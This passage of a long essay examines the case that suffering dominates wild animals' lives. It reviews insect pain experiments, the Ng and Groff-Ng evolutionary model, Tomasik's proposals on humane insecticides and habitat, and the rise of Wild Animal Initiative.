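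Rethink Priorities, a research organization, has reservations about using neuron counts at all. It points out that the usual arguments for them assume that information processing is what matters and that neuron counts are a proxy for it. The philosopher Bob Fischer's team has tried combining several measures instead, but the result still depends heavily on which model they choose. According to a comment under *Might intense agony be widespread?*, a shrimp has 40% of the value of a human on Fischer's equality model and 0.035% on his neurophysiological one, a more than thousandfold difference.

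### What experiments show about insects

Insects can detect and avoid harm, an ability called nociception. But a person who touches a hot stove pulls their hand back before feeling anything, so avoidance alone doesn't show that an animal feels pain. Researchers therefore look for responses that last, change with circumstances or depend on the brain.

Fischer (2025), in *The Case for Insect Consciousness*, writes that for years he argued against insect pain more often than for it, and that comparing species changed his mind. He describes an experiment, in the magazine Asterisk, in which researchers offered hungry fruit flies a liquid laced with capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot. Normal flies drank it readily. Genetically modified flies took a sip, ran away and rubbed their mouthparts with their front legs. They eventually starved to death rather than drink more, so their response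 was more than a brief reflex.

After researchers amputated a leg, fruit flies tried to escape from a 38 °C surface that had not bothered them before, and this sensitivity lasted 21 days. Headless flies could not complete the escape.

Vorjans, Barrett and Czaczkes (2026), in *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia in the ant*, looked for the same effect in black garden ants. Ants are an interesting test because workers readily sacrifice themselves for the colony and so might have less use for pain. The researchers anaesthetized the ants, then either cut off the end of one middle leg, burned it, or only handled it. They put each ant on a slowly warming plate 20 minutes, one day and four days later. Uninjured ants sped up sharply at 38 °C, a temperature they also avoided when given a choice. Four days after the injury, the ants that had lost part of a leg sped up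 at 36 °C, but the burned ants did so only at 40 °C. Measured by the share of time spent moving, both injured groups reacted at 38 °C and the uninjured ants at 40 °C.

This is decent evidence that injury makes ants more sensitive for days. The burned ants' mixed results weaken it, as does the way Vorjans and colleagues set the thresholds. They defined each threshold as the first temperature at which a group moved significantly more than its own baseline, so a two-degree gap between groups is weaker evidence than a direct comparison would be. They also say that lasting sensitivity doesn't prove pain.

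Other recent work supports the same conclusion. *Da forskerne svei følehornet til sirisser* (Bergstrøm, 2026) reports that crickets reacted as if in pain when researchers singed an antenna. *Caterpillars suppress nocifensive behaviours during the quiescent 'sphinx' state* (Kondakath, Messinger and colleagues, 2025) reports that hornworm caterpillars respond less to harmful stimuli after a gentle disturbance makes them curl up, and that they need their brain to enter this state. The caterpillar study matters for Tomasik's argument because caterpillars are larvae, and most insects die before adulthood.

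There are still good reasons to doubt that insects suffer. Biologists often treat an animal's trade-offs between harm and reward as a sign of pain. But Brown and Birch, in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of pain?*, note that a nematode can make simple trade-offs with a mechanism that may be too simple for conscious experience. They conclude that the strength of the evidence depends on the kind of trade-off and the nervous system behind it. In The Biologist's *Six-legged suffering*, sceptics argue that engineers could program a robot to behave in similar ways without anyone thinking it conscious. Some insects also seem to ignore severe injuries. A locust, for example, can go on feeding while a mantis eats it. Tomasik (2017), in *Which Stimuli Are Painful to Invertebrates?*, concludes that invertebrates plausibly suffer from some stimuli and not from others. If so, we can't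 assume that being eaten feels to an insect as it would to us.

Most of the evidence comes from a few species. Vorjans and colleagues describe pain as plausible in some orders of adult insects. They find the strongest support for flies and for the order that includes cockroaches and termites, and substantial support for ants, bees and wasps. The mites and springtails that make up most of Tomasik's total are not in any of these groups. A 40% chance of sentience seems defensible for a fly, and may even be too low, but the fly experiments don't support using the same figure for a mite.

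Walter Veit was one of 126 academics and professionals who asked British ministers in November to set up a process for reviewing new evidence of sentience, which he says is mounting for certain insects (*Breaking News*, 2026). He is also one of the two philosophers who made the case for good lives in the wild, so someone can believe that insects may well be sentient and still reject Tomasik's view of their lives.

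### When young animals become sentient

In the journal version of the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik relies mainly on a 2005 European Food Safety Authority report for evidence that many young animals can already suffer when they die. According to the report, animals that are well developed at birth probably feel pain earlier than those that are not. Animals in eggs also have less need to suppress awareness than unborn mammals, whose movements could injure the mother. Tomasik adds that many fish, amphibians and invertebrates can hatch early in response to signals from their surroundings, such as vibrations like a predator's.

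But the passage he quotes from the report supports a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. It says that most fish and amphibians have larvae that are not well developed at hatching, and it attributes the potential for awareness before hatching only to well-developed ones. Early hatching shows that an embryo can respond to a threat, but it might do so without feeling anything.

Later sources disagree about when young animals become sentient. According to RSPCA Australia's *At what stage of development do animals become sentient?*, expert bodies say mammals are first at risk of poor welfare at the start of the last third of development. But Mellor et al. (2010), in *When do Mammalian Young Become Sentient?*, concluded that consciousness appears only after birth in every mammal examined. British laboratory rules protect zebrafish larvae from five days after fertilization, though a veterinary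 surgeon who works with the rules says in *Becoming Legal Animals* that a fish probably feels "not much different" from one day to the next.

These uncertainties affect the total as much as the uncertainties about adult insects do, because so many animals die in their first days of life. The 10% chance that Bentham's Bulldog gave early fish larvae is a reasonable guess, but nobody has the evidence to distinguish 10% from 1%.

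### Does evolution make early death hurt less?

Ng's 1995 paper contained a mathematical argument as well as the argument from surplus offspring. In his model, an animal either succeeds in breeding and feels enjoyment, or fails and suffers. Natural selection favours a large gap between the two feelings because the gap motivates the animal, but feelings use up resources. Ng assumed that each extra unit of resources produces less additional feeling than the one before, and that this relationship is the same for enjoyment and suffering.

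Because failures are more common than successes, a species bears the burden of strong suffering many times over. Selection should therefore make each failure feel less intense than each success, but Ng concluded that failures are so numerous that total suffering must still exceed total enjoyment.

Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, showed that this doesn't follow. Suppose f(C) is the strength of feeling that a cost C produces, and there are n failures for each success. Selection does best when the last unit of suffering cost adds n times as much feeling as the last unit of enjoyment cost, so n equals f′(suffering cost) divided by f′(enjoyment cost). Total suffering is n times f(suffering cost). Substituting for n shows that suffering exceeds enjoyment only when f × f′ is larger at the suffering cost than at the enjoyment cost. Since f × f′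 is half the slope of f², whether suffering exceeds enjoyment depends on whether f² flattens as costs rise. Ng had assumed only that f flattens.

Groff and Ng illustrate this with f(C) = ln(αC + 1), where α is how much feeling a given cost produces. The square of this function gets steeper at low costs and flatter at high ones, so either suffering or enjoyment can be greater. The table applies their formulas to four invented cases. M is the average budget for feelings per animal, and αM is roughly an animal's capacity for feeling.

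| αM | Failures per success | Suffering in each failure | Total suffering | Enjoyment in the one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.11 | 0.95 | 2.30 |
| 1 | 99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 4.61 |
| 9 | 9 | 1.71 | 15.4 | 3.91 |
| 9 | 99 | 1.62 | 160 | 6.21 |

When αM is 1, enjoyment exceeds suffering, and making failure more common cuts the suffering in each failure by about nine-tenths. When αM is 9, suffering far exceeds enjoyment, and each failure hurts almost as much at 99 failures per success as at nine. In this version of the model, then, nearly certain early death greatly dulls pain only in animals that don't feel much to begin with, though people often take the correction to mean that evolution dulls pain whenever early death is nearly certain.

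In a post about the paper, Zach Groff (now Freitas-Groff) worried that the original result had influenced many people who had never looked at the proof, because later writers cited it and then cited one another. Tomasik commented that friends had told him in 2006 that the proof was too speculative and not very realistic biologically. He said he had never thought it "more than an extremely weak argument" for the predominance of suffering, but he had quoted its conclusion in the journal essay without that warning. He thinks it is better to watch videos of animals, read about their lives and judge how much pain and pleasure they feel, even though people who do this may read human feelings into the animals. Groff agreed that arguments like the one in the model deserve little weight.

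Lukas Gloor's February 2026 post on the EA Forum, which also questioned whether evolution can simply reduce suffering, compares mayflies with sea turtles. He finds it plausible that injuries hurt adult mayflies less, since they live for only a day or two and mainly need to mate. Baby sea turtles also face a very high chance of early death, but a survivor may live for 50 to 80 years and will need its limbs throughout. It benefits from pain that teaches it to protect them, and evolution has no way to switch that pain on only after the dangerous early weeks. This argument is convincing for turtles and long-lived fish, but most insects are closer to the mayfly.

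Gloor also distinguishes pain that teaches an animal a lesson from lasting states such as hunger and fear. An animal that got used to hunger would stop looking for food, so hunger can't fade just because it is common. This is a good reason to expect hungry larvae to stay hungry, but their hunger need not be intense, since a mild urge could keep an animal feeding if nothing stronger competed with it. Gloor adds that some suffering has no function. Internal parasites can cause pain that no behaviour will relieve, and arthritis often comes after an animal has finished breeding, when natural selection is weak. He sees no equally common accident that leaves animals constantly happy, because an animal in permanent bliss would probably stop doing what it needs to survive. Arthritis adds little to the total suffering of animals that die within days of hatching, but parasites can still affect them.

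## What to do about it, and how the idea became a cause in effective altruism

### Persuasion before intervention

In the Center on Long-Term Risk text, Tomasik writes that people can't yet solve the problem of wild-animal suffering without risking disaster, and that the best first step is to get more people to care about it. Wider concern would speed up research and make future generations more careful with any power they gain over nature. Someone can accept this advice without believing that suffering outweighs happiness in the wild, because it requires only that many wild animals suffer and that people might one day be able to help.

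Tomasik would begin outreach with philosophers, animal activists, scientists and transhumanists (people who want to use technology to overcome biological limits). He would leave the general public for later, because meat-eaters already use the cruelty of nature to make the case for vegetarianism look absurd. Someone about to give up chicken might hear that the same reasoning leads to research on helping wildlife and lose interest in both. Tomasik compares the animal movement to a worm that inches forward one segment at a time, and thinks early outreach can at least influence where the head points.

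Tomasik's research agenda covers which animals are sentient, how often they feel hunger, fear or satisfaction, and whether some ecosystems contain less suffering than others. Pablo Stafforini suggested to him that animals might one day wear devices that continuously record brain activity linked to pleasure and pain. These devices would supply data that Tomasik and Plant lacked when they argued about the zebra, but the data wouldn't settle how much pleasure it takes to outweigh a given amount of pain.

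### Less painful insecticides

Tomasik's most concrete proposal is to make insecticides less painful. Farmers already kill insects in enormous numbers, so replacing a slow poison with a quick one could reduce suffering whether insects' lives are good or bad. In Essays on Reducing Suffering's *Humane Insecticides*, he imagines paying farmers the extra cost of a kinder product and estimates the benefit per dollar as

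R = p × n × f × (1 − s) / c

Here p is the probability that insects feel pain, n is the number of insects on a hectare, f is the share that the spray kills, s is the painfulness of death by spraying relative to the death it replaces, and c is the extra cost of spraying a hectare. If two insects each suffer half as much as they otherwise would have, that counts as one painful death prevented. Tomasik gave each input a range of values and found that a dollar would prevent about 250,000 painful deaths on average.

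The average depends heavily on the upper ends of his ranges. With the middle value of each input (a 4% chance of pain, 3.3 million insects per hectare, 80% of them killed, a death 60% as painful and an extra cost of $4.50), the result is about 9,000. That would still be very cheap, but Tomasik calls his values for s speculation, and he assumed that the kinder product would raise a farmer's chemical costs by half.

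He also worries that the idea could backfire. If the new product spared insects that farmers weren't trying to kill, their populations might grow and more of them would die painfully in other ways. Whether the extra insects are a harm depends on whether their lives are bad, which is the question the proposal was meant to avoid.

In 2011 Tomasik asked Lockwood, the entomologist, to rank methods of insect control by humaneness. Lockwood's tentative list began with keeping insects away from crops. It ranked nerve poisons above fungi and parasites, which tend to kill slowly, so a humane farm would not necessarily be organic.

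Humane insecticides have since received modest attention. Wild Animal Initiative (2019), now the main organization supporting research on wild animals' welfare, listed them as an early interest when it announced its founding. In *Improving pest management for wild insect welfare*, a report for the group, Howe (2019) estimated that insecticides kill or harm 3.5 quadrillion insects a year on about 100 million acres of American farmland, or roughly 86 million per hectare. The range an expert friend gave Tomasik went up to only 50 million, so his higher values may be plausible. A LessWrong post, *Humane pesticides are massively morally urgent*, credits Tomasik with the idea and complains that nobody has funded it.

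### Keeping wild ecosystems out of space

Tomasik thinks the future matters more than anything people could do for insects now. He worries about terraforming (making a planet such as Mars habitable for life from Earth) and directed panspermia (sending probes to seed other planets with living material). He also worries that computer simulations of evolution could become detailed enough for the animals in them to feel pain.

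In an essay about applied welfare biology on his site Essays on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik argues that these projects are easier to oppose than existing wilderness is to change, partly because few people would miss them. People who feel bound to preserve existing nature don't usually feel bound to create more of it, and anyone who deliberately made a new ecosystem would have to explain why its animals should suffer. He concedes that the scenarios sound like science fiction and give supporters little to do beyond research and outreach.

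This recommendation depends on his pessimism more than it appears to. A utilitarian who thought wild animals' lives were good on average would have a reason to spread them. But many people believe it is wrong to create miserable lives and not wrong to refrain from creating happy ones, and for them a serious chance that the lives would be bad is reason enough not to spread wild animals. How much priority the issue deserves is a separate question, because it depends on multiplying an enormous number of possible animals by a probability nobody knows.

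### Are fewer wild animals better?

In 2016 Ng wrote that counting animals' welfare strengthens the case for conservation. In a reply on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik used Ng's own 1995 argument for fewer miserable animals against this claim. He added that most wild animals are far too small and numerous for people to look after. Clearing a forest or paving a field kills many animals painfully, but the land then supports far fewer for decades. Tomasik submitted the reply to the journal *Animal Sentience*, which did not publish it.

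He has since said that "habitat" was the wrong word for the title, because he meant plant growth, or the part of it that feeds sentient animals. When ranchers irrigate a desert to graze cattle, they destroy a natural habitat but grow more plants, which can feed more insects. His reasoning implies that the ranchers should have left the desert alone.

The focus on plant growth leads to some odd conclusions. Tomasik approves of pulling elephants out of the mud, partly because an elephant eats plants that would otherwise feed many smaller animals. He thinks meat production, especially beef, may well prevent more suffering in the wild than it causes, since livestock graze on about a quarter of ice-free land. If so, vegetarians who give up beef for the animals' sake might be increasing animal suffering overall.

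As evidence that people already reduce wild-animal suffering, Tomasik cites reports that vertebrate populations had fallen by about half in 40 years and that invertebrates had declined by 45%. Both figures are averages of separate declines, so the total number of animals may not have fallen by the same amount. Neither figure shows whether the missing animals would have had bad lives.

All of this depends on wild animals' lives containing more suffering than happiness. If the average small animal's life is even slightly good, paving a field destroys happiness, and the earlier doubts about dying larvae and sentient mites apply fully here. Ng opposed destroying nature because he expected people to learn how to improve animals' lives. Tomasik doubts that anyone could do this for insects and small sea creatures without "god-like technology". Michael Plant, in *The Unproven (And Unprovable) Case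 For Net Wild Animal Suffering*, thought that some targeted interventions might help but that habitat destruction was unlikely to be justified. Plant's position is stronger, because an ecosystem is hard to restore and the estimate of its animals' welfare could easily turn out to be wrong.

Tomasik has his own reasons for caution. Many people love wilderness, and campaigning against it could permanently put them off the cause of reducing wild-animal suffering. Degraded land could also lead to shortages and wars, and he thinks even a slight loss of international cooperation might cause more suffering in the long run than the loss of habitat would prevent. He adds that environmental protection, especially action on climate change, may help the major powers compromise as they develop artificial general intelligence.

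These are reasons not to campaign for habitat loss, but Tomasik expresses little doubt that it reduces suffering in nature. In his essay on applied welfare biology, he writes that when parking lots are bad public relations, "we can know privately" that they are a safe bet.

### The case for leaving wildlife alone

Singer defended leaving wildlife alone in 1973, in answer to a question about whether people should stop lions from eating gazelles. Judging by humanity's record of trying to shape nature, he thought interference was more likely to increase suffering than reduce it.

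Tomasik replies that most of those past efforts weren't meant to help wild animals. This is true, but many failed because ecosystems are hard to predict, and they are just as hard to predict when the goal is to help animals. He also suspects that many human projects reduced suffering by shrinking habitats, but this will persuade only readers who already share his view of wild animals' lives.

Tomasik's better answer is that people already change nature constantly. Farmers spray and irrigate, cities spread, and governments decide how many animals to cull. He quotes Tyler Cowen's point that the choice is often between one form of interference and another. When the Australian government decided to cull starving kangaroos at an army base, Matthew Clarke and Ng used population ecology and welfare economics to study how the cull would affect the animals' total welfare. Tomasik calls their analysis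 crude, but it shows that someone can at least ask the question. If officials are going to act anyway, uncertainty is no reason to leave the animals out of the decision, though it may still be a good reason not to start anything new on a large scale.

Tomasik is also reluctant to target predators. In *Efforts to help wild animals should be effective, not idealistic*, he grants that hunting one kind of predator could increase predation, and says he generally prefers changing land use to altering food chains. He makes an exception for predators of large herbivores, because he thinks removing those predators would probably do good.

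In *Wild Animal Suffering is Intractable* (2018), the philosophers Delon and Purves develop Singer's practical worry into a more general argument. They accept that people have a reason to prevent suffering, including in the wild. But they argue that, given how ecosystems work, we have no reason to predict that a large intervention would reduce suffering rather than make it worse. They apply this argument to two proposals based on gene editing and conclude that anyone who wants to intervene first needs models that predict the effects on biodiversity, ecosystem function and the animals' well-being.

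This is a strong argument against releasing edited genes into a wild population, where a mistake could spread. It is weaker against paving a field, since anyone can predict that fewer animals will live there. The difficulty there is knowing whether fewer is better. The argument also doesn't count against small trials, which are one way to get data for such models.

### From a website to a movement

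According to Tomasik, the idea began to spread in early 2008, when Oscar Horta wrote to him about an essay on vegetarianism that Horta wanted to cite. Tomasik mentioned his essay on wild animals, and Horta agreed that the subject was important and discussed it with friends in Spain and Latin America. In 2009 one of them suggested that an online journal, *Pensata Animal*, ask animal ethicists what they thought about intervening in nature. Horta and Tomasik both wanted to start an organization, but Tomasik didn't have time, so Horta began work on one with friends. By about 2013 a new group, Animal Ethics, was preparing a website with the largest collection of writing on the subject so far.

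In 2010 Tomasik created a Facebook group called "Most of the world's animal suffering occurs in the wild". It reached about 70 members within weeks and then went quiet, and it lost most of its members when Facebook changed how groups worked. A friend revived it in March 2012. Tomasik met Adriano Mannino and Lukas Gloor there, who became close collaborators. The members voted to rename the group "Reducing wild-animal suffering", and it had 1,370 members by 30 August 2015.

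A Facebook group of that size is tiny for the animal movement, but some of its members were also deciding where effective altruists should give money. Members also argued about the subject on LessWrong and on Felicifia, a utilitarian forum where Tomasik was a regular. Robert Wiblin said in a talk that concern for wild animals had gone from a niche interest to "totally normal" within effective altruism in a couple of years. Tomasik adds that opinions remained mixed about what to do.

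Paid research came next. Abraham Rowe founded Utility Farm in 2016. Wild-Animal Suffering Research began the same year as a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation, according to EA Forum's *Wild Animal Initiative*, and later became independent under Persis Eskander. The two merged in January 2019 to form Wild Animal Initiative. The group explains in *Transparency* that, in practice, Utility Farm changed its name and took over the funds of Wild-Animal Suffering Research, whose remaining staff left. The new group then chose to focus on supporting academic research.

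### Wild Animal Initiative

Wild Animal Initiative (2025) reported a budget of $3.77 million for that year and a target of $4.1 million for 2026. By then it had awarded grants to 84 research teams. In its 2026 round, it received 400 expressions of interest and chose 13 projects. These projects will share $727,658 and study animals including urban rats, crickets, hermit crabs and minnows.

The money has come mostly from effective altruists. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, awarded the group $3.5 million in June 2021 and at one time supplied more than half of its budget, but it no longer funds work on wild animals. *Quick facts* now lists the Effective Altruism Animal Welfare Fund, the Navigation Fund and a fund run by Animal Charity Evaluators among the group's key funders. Animal Charity Evaluators, which reviews animal charities for donors, first recommended the group in November 2020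 and renewed its recommendation in *Announcing our 2025 Charity Recommendations* (2025).

In *Core Concepts* (2023), the group treats net-negative lives as a possibility that researchers should investigate, rather than assuming that nature contains net suffering, and asks which interventions would help under a range of assumptions. Contraception is one candidate that both optimists and pessimists about wild animals' lives could support. In some populations, fewer births could mean fewer early deaths without reducing the number of animals alive at a time. This would prevent the shortest and worst lives and leave more food for the other animals.

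The group also plans to act in small steps. *Ensuring positive outcomes when managing wildlife for welfare* (2026) recommends starting with one species and one cause of suffering, monitoring the effects on other animals, and expanding gradually. The group is willing to make "safe mistakes", interventions that might not help on balance but are easy to reverse. This is a sensible way to begin, and it answers part of Delon and Purves's objection. But a trial in one park may not show what would happen across a continent, and it would be very hard to monitor animals nobody can count, such as soil mites.

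Rodent control shows how difficult even a modest step can be. Poisons that stop blood from clotting kill rats slowly and painfully, so the group would like cities and farms to use contraceptives instead. Pilot projects have repeatedly failed to show that existing contraceptives work in the field. The group wants to run a prize competition for a better method, which would cost $1 million to $3 million in addition to planning costs. A commenter on the funding appeal worried that the effects on other animals might be larger than the effects on the rodents. Tomasik had a similar worry about insecticides.

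Wild Animal Initiative's first field study deals with a more basic problem, which is how to measure welfare. The group set out to learn how water, noise and land use affect the welfare of house sparrows, starting with a pilot study to find a reliable measure. The researchers have completed the fieldwork and published a first paper. However, the group warned in *House sparrow field research update* that the sample was small and might only show which measures looked promising. The main results so far concern methods, and the project has not yet shown whether a quiet, well-watered site gives a sparrow a better life.

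*Wild Animal Initiative*, Animal Charity Evaluators' 2025 review of the group of that name, credits the group's own researchers with validating two welfare measures. Their work includes a method for combining animals' welfare at each age into an estimate for a whole life, which Tomasik and his critics have had to guess at. The reviewers found no evidence yet that other researchers widely use these measures, and they couldn't reliably estimate how much suffering a dollar prevents. They recommended the group anyway because they found its plan for building a new academic field convincing.

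Tomasik might be disappointed by some of the group's priorities. *The scope of wild animal welfare science* accepts that insects may be sentient but rates research on most invertebrates as much less tractable than research on other animals. The group funds some work on invertebrates, but its main practical proposal concerns rats and its first field study concerns sparrows, whereas Tomasik had told readers to picture ants and copepods. The group hasn't ruled out his conclusion about habitat. It asks whether people should reduce populations whose lives are inevitably bad, and says that welfare data might someday guide land-use decisions but that nobody knows enough to use it that way now.

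### How much of this is Tomasik's doing

The best evidence for Tomasik's influence is the sequence of events from his exchange with Horta to the Facebook group and the forums, though he is the main source for it. The EA Forum profile that gives him so much credit also comes from within the movement. In a 2016 research plan, the Center on Long-Term Risk, which he had helped found, called his 2009 essay "seminal" and said it had motivated further work. According to the EA Forum, he also served on the board of Animal Charity Evaluators from 2012 to 2015, several years before it recommended Wild Animal Initiative. These ties make the praise less independent, but they also show he was close to the people and institutions that turned the subject into a cause.

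Scholars outside that circle have also cited his work. Google Scholar listed 215 citations of the journal version by December 2025. The political philosophers Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka cited the online text in 2013, before any journal had published it, and Delon and Purves cite both the journal essay and the unpublished piece on habitat loss. It is unusual for academics to cite a self-published essay, though a citation doesn't show that the essay changed anyone's mind.

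The academic field also has origins outside Tomasik's work. In *Extending Animal Welfare Science to Include Wild Animals*, Veit and Browning (2026) trace it to Ng's 1995 paper and write that scientists paid almost no attention to his proposals. Wild Animal Initiative's explanation of net-negative lives cites Horta's 2010 article and Browning and Veit, but not Tomasik. Pearce also wrote about suffering in nature before Tomasik did. Rowe and Eskander, not Tomasik, founded the two organizations that merged to form Wild Animal Initiative.

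Ng's paper made a good argument in an academic journal but went almost unnoticed for years. Tomasik found readers who were willing to give money and change careers because of an argument, and kept writing for them until some did. Horta was already working on how to compare the interests of different species when he wrote to Tomasik, and might well have taken up wild-animal suffering without him. It is harder to think of anyone else who would have persuaded effective altruists to take insect suffering seriously so early.
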